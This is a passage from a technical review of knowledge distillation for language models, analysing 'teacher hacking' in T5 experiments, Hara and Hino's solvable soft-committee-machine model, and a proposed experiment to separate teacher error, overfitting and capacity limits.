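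The true distance could therefore still rise later. If the teacher's own true distance is above 17, the student's must eventually rise, provided that the student is large enough to become a perfect copy. If the teacher's is below 17, a perfect copy would have a smaller true distance than the student had at epoch 50, and any later rise would have to follow a further improvement. The fresh-data runs on the other datasets ended with smaller distances between student and teacher, about 4.2 for translation and 1.5 for instruction following, and showed no rise either. Since these distances are sums over responses of different lengths, a smaller number doesn't necessarily mean a closer copy. The experiments establish that fresh data prevented the failure over 50 epochs, but they don't show that it can't occur on fresh data.

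A developer can compare a student with its teacher in this way without an oracle, because the second term in the formula depends only on responses from real experts and the probabilities that the two models assign to those responses. If the teacher has the lower average log-loss on the responses, the student is above the line.

### Data coverage as an explanation

Research on learning from human preferences suggests another reason that fixed data cause trouble. In offline preference learning, a reference model writes pairs of responses, people or other judges choose the better response in each, and a language model trains on this fixed set of comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute over-optimisation in this setting to limited coverage, because the model drifts towards responses that the comparisons don't include, where the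 estimated reward is unreliable.

Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) over responses *a* written by the trained model π, where π_ref is the reference model. The coefficient is 1 if the two models are identical. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100, and few of the comparisons will involve that answer. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, which depends on the logarithm of this ratio. Huang and colleagues show that this penalty is too weak, and add one based on the ratio itself, the chi-squared divergence.

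They also say that over-optimisation is distinct from classical overfitting. A model trained on comparisons that leave out some possible responses can't learn what would have happened if it had given them. As support, they point out that online methods, which collect new feedback during training, reduce over-optimisation. (Their abstract nevertheless describes the model as one that "overfits to inaccuracies" in the reward, so researchers in this area don't keep the two terms strictly apart.)

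The T5 results resemble this account in that fresh responses helped and a narrower range of prompts usually hurt, but "online" means something different in preference learning. There, new feedback comes from a judge and can correct errors in the estimated reward, whereas fresh responses in the T5 experiment leave the teacher's errors unchanged. They can only give the student more information about the teacher. In the T5 runs, coverage therefore explains why a student generalises badly from limited text, which is close to what most people mean by overfitting.

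This may also explain why newly generated responses did not prevent over-optimisation in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward-model experiment. The proxy reward model never received new labels, so optimisation could still exploit its errors.

Coverage-based methods require knowing which model produced the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers in which the chi-squared method fails because the reference model did not write the training data. The method treats its estimate for a poor answer as accurate because the reference model often gives that answer, although the data may contain few examples of it. This problem does not arise in the T5 experiment, where the researchers know that the teacher wrote all the fixed responses.

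A more directly relevant theory comes from Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, who ask how close a student can get to its teacher with a given number of training responses. Their guarantees have the form

KL(student ‖ teacher) ≤ C_app · (smallest KL that any available student achieves) + C_est · log(|Π|/δ) / T

where Π is the set of possible students, |Π| is their number, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and *T* is the number of independent responses. C_app and C_est are factors that depend on the setting. The first term reflects the student's limited capacity, and the second reflects limited data.

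Liu and colleagues prove that fixed teacher-written responses can give as good a guarantee as fresh student-written ones. One sufficient condition, a form of coverage, is that the teacher gives every response a possible student might write at least some fixed fraction of the probability the student gives it. Their method also caps how much each response can add to the loss, because a few large losses on text that a student would almost never write can otherwise make a good student look worse than it is.

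By this theory, fixed data do harm only by keeping *T* small. Going through the same 200,000 responses 50 times leaves *T* at 200,000, whereas 50 epochs of fresh teacher-written responses raise it to 10 million and make the second term 50 times smaller. This is consistent with the larger teacher distance on fixed data, but a bound of this kind can't predict the gap between 9 and 7.

The theory fits the prompt experiments less well. Five responses to one article are less independent than five responses to five articles, so we would expect the teacher distance to get worse with fewer prompts, but it barely changed. The theory also doesn't cover the distance between the teacher and the truth, so it can't explain why using fewer prompts affected the true distance so much more.

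### Repeated epochs in later work

Repetition has had very different effects in training on a teacher's written reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models on long worked solutions written by other models, mostly in mathematics, coding and general instruction following. They held the number of training steps constant and varied the number of different examples. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science benchmarks after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200.

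The loss on held-out examples rose during this repetition, even as the benchmark scores improved. Log-loss on teacher-written text tracks the forward-KL distance to the teacher, so the student was moving further from its teachers while getting better at the task, which is the reverse of teacher hacking. The student trained only on the teachers' tokens, not their probabilities, so the result doesn't transfer directly to soft distillation. But it shows that answers can improve while divergence on held-out text gets worse, and the same could be true during the T5 student's late rise in true distance.

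Part of the benchmark gain came from finishing more answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and nearly 89% after 32. More epochs did not always help. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, peaked at 29.1% with 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128, although in these runs more epochs also meant fewer different examples.

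Kopiczko and colleagues also compared two teachers, which helps to distinguish a shortage of data from a flawed teacher. They trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and average accuracy rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase in examples raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 20.8%. If the student's main problem had been too few examples, adding more should have helped with either teacher.

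However, the results don't show that the weaker teacher made its student worse. The best pass rate (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among several attempts) fell from 54.0% to 49.5% when Kopiczko and colleagues quadrupled the training budget, but the best average accuracy barely changed, and two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Students trained on the teacher's solutions with wrong final answers did about as well as those trained on its correct solutions, and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions helped because they came from harder problems.

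*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) provides some evidence that reuse and teacher errors can combine. The student writes a set of responses once, the teacher scores them once, and the student trains on those scores repeatedly, so any error in them persists throughout training. The researchers first trained the student on problems the teacher had solved. They measured how this changed the probability of each token in responses to problems the teacher had failed, and used the changes to decide how much weight to give each of those responses in distillation.

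This improved results in mathematics and coding by up to 2.7 percentage points over the same method without the weights. On several benchmarks it matched or beat methods that use fresh responses, with about 22 hours of GPU time instead of 36 to 48. Since the weighting added no new responses, some of the shortfall on fixed data probably came from unhelpful teacher scores. However, the extra stage of training on solved problems may account for part of the gain.

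## A solvable model that separates teacher error from limited student capacity

Tiapkin and colleagues don't report the teacher's distance from the truth, which would have helped to diagnose the T5 student. Hara and Hino study distillation in networks simple enough that they can calculate this distance and every other error. They also build the teacher's flaw in by hand, so they know exactly what the teacher gets wrong and can vary the size of the flaw without changing anything else.

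### The truth, the teacher and the student

All three are soft committee machines. A soft committee machine is a neural network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the network adds up the results with equal weight. Hara, Saitoh and Shouno (2017), in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning*, describe this as a majority vote of the units. In the version that Hara and Hino use, a network with *M* units has the output

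output = (1/√M) Σ_m g(y_m), with g(y) = erf(y/√2)

where y_m is the weighted sum in unit *m* and erf is the error function, which supplies the S-shape.

The true function has M₀ units in two groups. One hidden factor, U₁, drives the first group, and another, U₂, drives the second. A third factor, U₃, affects every unit in the true function but is missing from the teacher. Each factor is a particular weighted sum of the inputs, so U₃ is present in the data even though the teacher ignores it. With the paper's settings, the weighted sum in a unit of group *g* is

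Truth: y = √0.5 · U_g + √0.5 · ε + √δ · U₃

Teacher: y = √0.5 · U_g + √0.5 · ε′

The terms ε and ε′ are details specific to a single unit. All the factors and details are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the teacher's details are unrelated to the truth's. The mismatch strength δ sets how much the missing factor matters. The teacher has as many units as the truth, and the student learns the weights of its *K* units.

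At each step the student receives a new random input and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. When the inputs have very many dimensions, the random differences between examples average out, and a few numbers describe the whole student: how strongly its units respond to the teacher's factors, how much each unit's sum varies, and how closely units in the same group vary together. Hara and Hino track these numbers with differential equations instead of training actual networks.

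### An identity for the difference between the two errors

Write t₀, *t* and *s* for the outputs of the truth, the teacher and the student on the same input. The model has three errors, each averaged over all possible inputs:

Imitation error: E_ts = ½ · average of (t − s)²

True error: E_t₀s = ½ · average of (t₀ − s)²

Teacher's own error: E_t₀t = ½ · average of (t₀ − t)²

The imitation error and the true error correspond to the teacher distance and the true distance in the earlier table of three measurements, but they use squared error instead of KL divergence. Hara and Hino's diagnostic is the difference between them, Δ = E_t₀s − E_ts.

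Since t₀ − s is the sum of (t₀ − t) and (t − s), squaring it gives

(t₀ − s)² − (t − s)² = (t₀ − t)² + 2(t₀ − t)(t − s)

Averaging both sides and halving them gives the identity

Δ = E_t₀t + average of (t₀ − t)(t − s)

The factor (t₀ − t) is the teacher's error, and (t − s) is the student's error in imitating the teacher. Their average product is negative when the student tends to deviate from the teacher toward the truth, and positive when it tends to deviate away from the truth.

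In a two-dimensional example, the truth is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (1, 0), and the student moves from (0.5, 1) to (1.2, 0.6) during training.

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance to the teacher | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| Squared distance to the truth | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Difference | 0 | 1.40 |

The teacher's own squared distance from the truth is 1. The product of the miss and the residual is −0.5 at the start and 0.2 at the end. Without the factor of one half, the identity counts this product twice, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 + 0.4 = 1.40. (The paper's errors do carry the factor of one half, so they would be 0.625 falling to 0.20 and 0.625 rising to 0.90.)

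The student imitated the teacher better while its true error grew, which fits the definition of teacher hacking. It improved vertically, where the teacher is right, but its horizontal error grew from half the teacher's to slightly more than the teacher's. At both points, the student was still further from the truth than the teacher, so copying the teacher perfectly would have reduced its error. The T5 student may have been in the same position.

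### What the mismatch changes

Hara and Hino's main theorem is that if δ increases and everything else stays the same, the student's training and its imitation error do not change, but its true error strictly increases, and so does the difference between the two errors.

The first half follows from the set-up. Every update depends only on *t* − *s*, and neither the teacher nor the student contains U₃, so the imitation error follows the same curve whether the teacher is missing a minor factor or a major one. The same objection applied to using the teacher distance to detect teacher hacking in the T5 runs, and in this model it can be proved.

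The second half takes some calculation. Expanding the square gives

E_t₀s = ½ · average of t₀² − average of t₀s + ½ · average of s²

The last term doesn't involve δ. The average of t₀² grows with δ, because U₃ pushes all the true function's units in the same direction. The average of t₀s shrinks or stays the same, because the variation U₃ adds to the true function is unrelated to the student. Both changes raise the true error.

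The increase is also larger for a more complex truth. Details specific to each unit tend to cancel when the network sums its units, but a factor shared by all units accumulates. The number of pairs of units grows as M₀², and the normalisation divides by M₀, so the effect grows roughly in proportion to M₀.

In this model, making the student larger doesn't help it recover U₃. Its units could respond to U₃, since they can take any weighted sum of the inputs, but training on the teacher's outputs doesn't lead them to. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression under a stricter condition. If every feature available to the student is also available to the teacher, the student cannot capture any part of the truth that the teacher cannot learn.

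### The phase diagrams

Hara and Hino's phase diagrams map how the system behaves under different settings. They cover 48 combinations of true functions with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 units and students with 1 to 8 units, each at mismatch strengths of 0, 0.05 and 0.15. Each student trained on 150 new inputs per input dimension, until it stopped changing. Mismatch doesn't affect training, so they needed to solve the equations only once for each combination and could evaluate the same student against all three versions of the true function.

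They sort the results into regimes with two thresholds.

| Regime | Imitation error | True error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | At most 0.15 | At most 0.18 |
| Teacher-miss | At most 0.15 | Above 0.18 |
| Capacity-limited | Above 0.15 | Above 0.18 |

At zero mismatch, every student on the map is either good or capacity-limited, and only the very small ones are capacity-limited. With a 12-unit truth, imitation error is about 0.34 for a one-unit student and about 0.09 for large students. As mismatch grows, the contours of imitation error do not move, but a teacher-miss region spreads from the side of the map with the most complex truths. At a mismatch of 0.15 and 12 units, the difference reaches about 0.27. This difference hardly depends on the student's size, so Hara and Hino warn against relying on a larger student in this region.

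They call the regime maps auxiliary because the boundaries depend on the thresholds. They estimated the training equations by random sampling, and the boundaries kept their overall shape with a quarter as many samples and with four times as many.

Part of the spread towards complex truths comes from larger outputs, because the thresholds are fixed numbers that don't scale with output size. At a mismatch of 0.15, the paper's formulas give a difference of about 0.04 for a 2-unit truth and more than six times that for a 12-unit truth. But the mean square of the true output also rises, from 0.40 to 1.60. As a share of that mean square, the difference grows only from about 10% to 17%.

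The results in the capacity-limited column also depend partly on the set-up. Hara and Hino divide the student's units between the two groups, so a one-unit student has none for the second group. Missing that group accounts for about 0.28 of the student's error of 0.34. A real one-unit network could respond a little to both factors.

In these maps, the teacher always has as many units as the truth, so a larger teacher always comes with a harder task. The maps therefore can't answer the capacity-gap question of whether a larger teacher alone makes a student worse, as some experiments with real networks suggest.

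### A difference of zero does not mean a perfect teacher

At zero mismatch the difference is zero for every student in the maps, but the teacher still makes errors, because its unit-specific details differ from the truth's. Under the paper's settings, the average of g(u)·g(v) for two units with variance 1 and covariance *C* is

(2/π) · arcsin(C/2)

This is 1/3 for a unit paired with itself (C = 1) and 0.161 for different units in the same group (C = 0.5). The teacher's own error is the difference between these two numbers, about 0.17.

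The large student's true error is about 0.09, lower than its teacher's. The truth and the teacher have a shared part, and each also has details of its own. The student has learned only the shared part, so it differs from both the truth and the teacher by about 0.09. The teacher's error is twice as large because it lacks the truth's details and has the wrong ones in their place. In the identity, the average product is −0.17, which exactly cancels the teacher's own error.

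The cancellation continues when the mismatch is positive. For a large student and a 12-unit truth, the paper's formulas and its reported imitation error of about 0.09 give roughly these values:

| Mismatch strength | Teacher's own error | Average product | Difference | Student's true error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.44 | −0.17 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

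The difference understates the teacher's error by about 0.17 in each row. Even in the last row, which falls under teacher-miss, the student is closer to the truth than the teacher is. Hara and Hino suggest that a large imitation error with a small difference probably means the teacher is adequate and the student is too small. This is only a rule of thumb. At the starting point of the geometric example, the student was equally far from the truth and the teacher, so the difference was zero even though the teacher was wrong.

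Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, uses the same effect. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) gives conditions under which the student has a lower true loss than its teacher, and relates this gain to the misfit, or how much their predictions differ. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), a greater misfit can indicate a larger gain. In the zero-mismatch case of the model here, the student's advantage over its teacher equals its imitation error, so copying the teacher more closely would reduce that advantage.

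Hara and Hino simplify their equations by assuming that the student never learns the teacher's unit-specific details. This assumption, not a shortage of units, keeps the imitation error of large students near 0.09. Without it, a student with as many units as the teacher could in principle become an exact copy. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) reports that students much larger than a noiseless teacher can learn it perfectly from a stream of new examples.

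At zero mismatch, an exact copy of the teacher would have an imitation error of 0 and a true error of 0.17. If a student learned the shared factors first and the details later, its true error would fall to about 0.09 and then roughly double while its imitation error kept falling. That would be over-optimisation of the teacher on fresh data. This learning order is plausible because soft committee machines tend to pass through a plateau before their units specialise. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) analyses this plateau. Hara and Hino acknowledge that the difference could become positive at zero mismatch without their simplification, though they expect it to be small. They don't run the full equations, and their maps show only where training ends, so the model hasn't been used to look for a U-shaped curve.

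### Earlier models with a flawed teacher

Physicists and computer scientists studied models with a truth, an imperfect teacher and a student long before the term "teacher hacking" existed. Miyoshi and Okada, in *Analysis of on-line learning when a moving teacher goes around*, solved a version in which all three output a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The teacher keeps learning from the truth and never settles, while the student sees only the teacher's outputs. With their settings, the student ends with a smaller true error than the teacher if the student's learning rate (the size of its updates) is below 0.58. Small updates average over the teacher's changes, and this average is closer to the truth than the teacher is at any one moment.

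A student can average over several teachers in the same way. In Miyoshi and Okada's *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, using more teachers and more varied ones improves the student if its learning rate is below 1, but makes it worse if the rate is above 1.

Hara and Hino distinguish these random errors, which a student can average out, from a missing factor, which it can't. The distinction is useful, but a teacher can have both kinds of error, as theirs does. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning when a Moving Teacher Goes around*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada used a teacher that is structurally unable to represent the truth and also keeps moving. With a small learning rate, the student's true error temporarily drops below the teacher's and then returns to the same level. In *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*,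 Hirama and Hukushima (2008) compared moving teachers with frozen ones and found that movement significantly improves the student's temporary performance.

In these models the true error can rise even though the student never sees the same example twice. This is over-optimisation only if the student's distance from the teacher is falling at the same time, which can be checked in a related model. Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada (2007), in *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, used fixed, imperfect teachers that classify inputs by the sign of a weighted sum, and a student that changes its weights only when it disagrees with a teacher. At small learning rates, the student's true error reaches a minimum and then rises.

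Let R_J be the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and the truth's, and R_BJ the cosine of the angle between the student's weights and a teacher's. Either cosine is larger when the two models agree more often. Both start at zero, and the paper's equations imply that

R_BJ / R_J = constant

throughout training. Whenever the student moves away from the truth, it therefore moves away from its teachers as well, so the late rise is not over-optimisation. It isn't memorisation either, because every example is new. The equations point to a different cause. The student's weights shrink while its updates stay the same size, so each new example turns it further, and the disagreements between the teachers keep it from settling.

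This failure would raise the held-out loss just as overfitting does, but the training loss would rise too instead of continuing to fall. This is because a student that sees only new examples has, on average, the same loss on the next example as on held-out ones.

### What training-set error would add

Hara and Hino's model needs the same extra measurement. Its inputs are new at every step, so the student can't overfit, and the imitation error is both its training error and its held-out error. If someone reused a limited set of inputs, these two errors would differ, and Δ could fail to show the overfitting at all.

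Suppose an overfitted student acquires random errors unrelated to the teacher's miss. These errors increase the imitation error and the true error by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. In the geometric example, moving the student one unit straight up out of the plane would add 1 to both squared distances, making them 1.40 and 2.80, and the difference would still be 1.40.

Hara and colleagues had already produced such overfitting in a soft committee machine. They trained a 100-unit student on a two-unit teacher, repeatedly using the same 1,000 inputs, each with 1,000 dimensions. The student's error on those inputs fell well below its error on test inputs. Dropout, which the T5 researchers turned off, made the gap much smaller.

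Write E_train for the average of ½(t − s)² over the inputs the student trained on. The true error then splits into three parts:

E_t₀s = E_train + (E_ts − E_train) + Δ

A high E_train points to limited student capacity, a large gap between E_ts and E_train points to overfitting, and a high Δ points to the teacher's errors, subject to the cancellation described above.

Suppose two students both have an imitation error of 0.20 and a true error of 0.20. Hara and Hino's thresholds put both in the capacity-limited regime, where the recommended remedy is a larger student. That remedy is probably right if the first student has a training error of 0.19, but if the second has a training error of 0.02, it already has enough capacity to fit its examples and needs more of them.

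E_train is harder to calculate theoretically than the other errors. *Dynamical and Stationary Properties of On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets* explains that a theorist can ignore correlations among examples when the supply is unlimited, but real training reuses a limited set. *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I* tracks training and generalisation error separately, but only for single-layer networks and tasks that the student can learn perfectly. For soft committee machines, *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* describes a transition at which the training error jumps slightly as the training set grows, while the generalisation error doesn't change. Adding a flawed teacher to such a theory would let all three failures occur in one model.

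## What changes when the teacher is much larger: the T5-small comparison and its confounds

Most of the T5 results come from an 800M-parameter teacher and a 250M student. In an appendix, Tiapkin and colleagues also trained T5-small (77M) with either a 250M or an 800M teacher. They again used XSum and forward KL, and compared fixed with fresh data.

On fresh data, both distances fell throughout with either teacher. On fixed data, the true distance rose with either teacher, but the teacher distance stayed flat with the 250M teacher and rose slightly with the 800M one.

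| Teacher | Student | Size ratio | Teacher distance (fixed data) | True distance (fixed data) | Reading in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800M | 250M | 3.2 | Falls | Falls, then rises | Teacher hacking |
| 250M | 77M | 3.2 | Flat | Rises | Teacher hacking |
| 800M | 77M | 10.4 | Rises slightly | Rises | Ordinary overfitting |

Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that the last pair may have overfitted because its models differed more in size. If they are right, a developer with a very small student can catch the failure by checking whether the teacher distance rises on held-out prompts. With models closer in size, the distance may not rise, and the developer would have to look for a departure from the power law instead.

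The figure's caption contradicts the text about the true distance on fixed data. In the text, the distance increases for both pairs, but in the caption it decreases under the 250M teacher, which would mean the student is improving rather than failing. The text is probably right, because the researchers diagnose teacher hacking in both the text and the caption. They also write of a "declining" true metric on the other datasets, where the plot's caption has it clearly increasing, so they may have been thinking of performance, which declines as the distance grows.

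### Falling, flat and rising curves may have one cause

The flat curve of the 250M-to-77M run doesn't meet Definition 1, and the same problem arose with the translation and instruction-following datasets. Tiapkin and colleagues seem to treat it as teacher hacking because overfitting should make the curve rise. But overfitting can also leave the curve flat by cancelling out an improvement that would otherwise have happened.

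To see this, split the teacher distance on fixed data after *n* epochs into two parts:

D_fixed(n) = D_fresh(n) + G(n)

D_fresh is the distance the same student would have reached on fresh data, and *G* is the distance added by reusing responses. D_fresh falls during training and *G* grows, so whether the curve rises or falls depends on which changes faster.

In the main run, the power law for fresh data gives a D_fresh of about 9.5 after 10 epochs and 7.1 after 50, a fall of 2.4. The fixed-data student ended near 9, so *G* had reached about 1.9. If we assume for simplicity that *G* was still close to zero at epoch 10, the fixed-data curve fell by about 0.5 over the last 40 epochs. It would have been flat if *G* had reached 2.4, and would have risen by 0.6 if *G* had reached 3. A moderate change in *G* would therefore have moved the same run through all three rows of the table, even though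 the underlying problem was the same.

*G* is therefore a better comparison than the direction of the curve. Tiapkin and colleagues also ran both 77M pairs on fresh data, so they have the measurements needed to calculate *G*.

If the rise in the curve under the 800M teacher is real, the student was getting worse when measured against its teacher, so it would have got worse even if that teacher had been perfect. The teacher's errors may still have done harm, because a student can copy errors on some prompts while it overfits on others, and the true distance would include both effects.

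### How a larger teacher could make a small student overfit

The 77M student is the same size in both runs, so its size alone can't explain why they differed. A more promising explanation is how much of each teacher's behaviour the student can represent.

Suppose a teacher is overconfident only when an article quotes an anonymous source. A student too small to recognise such articles can't learn to be overconfident in just those cases, so it can't over-optimise towards this error. But the teacher's overconfidence still affects the training targets, and its effect is indistinguishable from random variation for a student that small. With limited examples, the student can overfit to that variation.

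Linear regression shows how this works. Let the student have *K* adjustable weights and *M* training examples. The teacher's output is the sum of a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't, which depends on other inputs and has variance b². The teacher is completely deterministic. If all the inputs are independent and follow a normal distribution, the least-squares student has these average squared errors in imitating the teacher:

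On training examples: b² · (1 − K/M)

On held-out examples: b² · (1 + K/(M − K − 1))

With 100 weights, 300 examples and b² = 0.1, the training error is 0.067 and the held-out error is 0.150. If a more complex teacher raises b² to 0.4 while the student and the number of examples stay the same, the errors become 0.267 and 0.601, and the gap between them is four times as large. If the student can represent everything the teacher does, b² and both errors are zero. With unlimited fresh examples, both errors approach b² and the overfitting disappears.

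This supports attributing the rise to the size gap, because it explains how such a gap could cause overfitting with soft targets. It is also consistent with the rise occurring only on fixed data, where repeated epochs would correspond to bringing the student closer to the least-squares solution.

However, the T5 results don't show that the 77M student was near the limit of its capacity. On fresh data it kept getting closer to the 800M teacher for the whole run, so limited capacity can't be the only thing that held it back on fixed data. Its distance from the teacher might still have eventually levelled off at a higher value than it would have with the 250M teacher. Comparing the two fresh-data runs could show this, ideally using the training loss per token.

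Smaller students also aren't always worse at picking up their teacher's peculiarities. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes experiments on networks with one hidden layer, in which students learned from a teacher's soft labels for some of the examples it had memorised and were tested on whether they could reproduce the rest. Where students recovered some of the held-out examples without fully matching the teacher, narrower students did better for every amount of data, even though wider students had more capacity to fit the soft labels. Summarisation is a very different task, so this result is only a reason not to assume that small students don't inherit their teacher's quirks.

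The size ratio is not enough to predict the shape of the curve either. The ratio is 3.2 for both pairs that Tiapkin and colleagues classify as teacher hacking, yet the teacher distance fell for one and was flat for the other. With the 800M teacher and the 250M student, the teacher distance fell on XSum and either fell or stagnated on the other datasets.

### What else differed between the runs

A larger teacher is usually also a better one. Both teachers learned from the same oracle's answers, and the 800M model probably came closer to the oracle, although the paper doesn't report either model's distance from it. A better teacher has fewer errors for the student to copy, which alone could make over-optimisation less prominent under the 800M teacher and leave overfitting as the more visible problem, even if the size gap had no effect.

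The two teachers also generated different summaries. Each teacher distance is an average over that teacher's own summaries, so the flat and rising curves are measured on different text. The true distance doesn't have this problem because the oracle generated the text for both runs.

Both 77M runs started from a student that had trained on the oracle's answers, at the checkpoint closest to the oracle. This student may have started closer to the oracle than its size would suggest. In the main run the true distance fell before it rose, but Tiapkin and colleagues describe only a rise for the 77M student on fixed data. If there was no initial fall, the student was closest to the oracle before distillation began, and it may simply have forgotten some of what it had learned from the oracle. However, fresh data improved the student from the same kind of starting point, so a good start can't cause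 the rise unless the data is also fixed.

The researchers list a single learning rate for XSum, 0.0003, which they chose from three candidates. They don't say whether they repeated the search for each pair. A rate that suits the 250M student could make the 77M student fit its training responses too quickly or too slowly, and the best rate may also depend on the teacher.

Noise matters more here than in the main run, because the two diagnoses differ only in whether a curve is flat or rises slightly. Tiapkin and colleagues smoothed their curves and mention no repeat runs. Towards the end of training, a smoothing filter has measurements on only one side, so the smoothed curve is least reliable in the epochs that determine its final direction. Another random seed, or another set of responses from the same teacher, might turn a slight rise into a flat line.

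Summing the held-out distances over tokens could have a similar effect, because it gives long responses much more influence on those distances than on the training loss, which is a per-token average. Suppose the student's divergence from its teacher is 0.30 per token on two held-out summaries, one of 20 tokens and one of 100. After more training, it is 0.20 on the short summary and 0.33 on the long one. The average of the per-token figures has fallen from 0.30 to 0.265, but the average of the sums has risen from 18 to 18.5. The student would appear to have started overfitting in the plots even though it had improved by the measure used in training. Plotting the held-out distance per token as well would show whether this happened, without any new training.

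Finally, the comparison uses only one dataset and one loss. One dataset is not enough to support a general rule about size, because the teacher distance varied so much between datasets for the same pair of models.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Tiapkin and colleagues tested 250M and 800M teachers with 77M and 250M students, in every combination except a 250M teacher with a 250M student. Without that combination, we can't tell whether the 800M teacher is harder for any student to learn from, or only for a student much smaller than the teacher.

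A fuller experiment would vary four things independently:

- **Teacher.** One 250M teacher and two 800M teachers, of which one is as far from the oracle as the 250M teacher and the other is as good as possible.
- **Student size.** 77M or 250M.
- **Data.** Fixed responses or fresh ones from the teacher.
- **Starting checkpoint.** A student fine-tuned on the oracle's answers, or one fine-tuned on its teacher's answers to the same prompts, which has learned nothing directly from the oracle.

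This gives 24 combinations, or 120 runs with five repeats of each. Comparing the 250M teacher with the equally good 800M teacher shows the effect of size, and comparing the two 800M teachers shows the effect of quality. Most of the extra work for fresh data is generating the responses, but all the students of one teacher can share the same 10 million responses. Each repeat should use a different set of fixed responses as well as a different random seed, because otherwise an unlucky set would affect every repeat in the same way.

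Stopping the larger model's fine-tuning early is one way to match the teachers' quality. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) includes a similar comparison in image classification, averaged over ten seeds. The researchers used a large, fully trained network as the teacher and selected the training images with either a small, fully trained network or an early checkpoint of the large one. The small network matched or beat the best early checkpoint at five of six levels of data reduction. An undertrained large model is therefore not a perfect substitute for a small one, and it would be sensible to match quality in a second way, for example by giving the 800M teacher fewer oracle answers.

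The same work suggests that the choice of text could matter as much as the choice of targets. With 90% of the images removed, the student reached 53.76% accuracy when the small network did the first stage of selection, filtering images by difficulty, and 39.94% when the large network did. In the T5 runs, the teacher writes the responses and supplies the probabilities, so changing the teacher changes both. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the 250M teacher write the responses while the 800M teacher supplies the probabilities, and then swapping their roles.

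To measure overfitting, let *R* be the change in teacher distance on fixed data between epoch 10 and epoch 50. The effect of the size gap is then the difference

[R(800M→77M) − R(250M→77M)] − [R(800M→250M) − R(250M→250M)]

where the 800M teacher is the one matched for quality. The result is positive if a larger teacher causes more overfitting in the small student than in the large one, and zero if it affects both equally. Subtracting the fresh-data change from each *R* would also remove differences in how fast the students learn. This kind of comparison needs repeats. If *R* varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expression above has a standard deviation of 0.6, and five repeats reduce it only to about 0.27.

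The four main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Larger teacher, same quality | Better teacher, same size | Larger student | Fresh data | Start without oracle answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student can't represent the teacher | Teacher distance rises more, mainly for the 77M student | Little change | Smaller rise | No rise, but the distance levels off higher | Late rise remains |
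| The student memorises responses from any teacher | Little change | Little change | Same or larger rise | No rise | Late rise remains |
| The student copies the teacher's errors | Little change in true distance | True distance rises less | True distance rises as much or more | True distance still rises if the student gets close enough to the teacher | Rise can remain |
| The student forgets what it learned from the oracle | Little change | Little change | Depends on how much it had learned | True distance rises here too | No rise |

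These are tendencies, and more than one explanation can be true. For instance, two teachers at the same distance from the oracle can still make different errors, so some change would be consistent with the third row even when size has no effect.

The existing runs fill in a few cells. Neither distance rose on fresh data, which counts against forgetting as a full explanation and means that copied errors did not raise the true distance within 50 epochs. The student-size column gives some support to Tiapkin and colleagues' explanation. Under the 800M teacher, the teacher distance fell for the 250M student and rose for the 77M student. If the students were merely memorising their responses, the larger one should have memorised them more easily. This would be stronger evidence if we knew *G* for each student, since a larger student may also improve faster, which would hide more of the harm from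 reuse.

The experiment should also report each teacher's distance from the oracle. The 77M student still differs greatly from its teacher, so the cancellation in Hara and Hino's identity could be large. The student's two distances alone then wouldn't show how good the teacher was.

### Controls for what comes from the teacher

Even a well-designed comparison of sizes can mistake a general effect of soft targets for something the student learned from its teacher. Soft targets discourage a model from being too confident whether or not the probabilities are informative. Label smoothing has this effect without a teacher. It takes a small share ε of the probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over all *V* possible answers:

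q(a) = (1 − ε) · [a is correct] + ε/V

where the bracket is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

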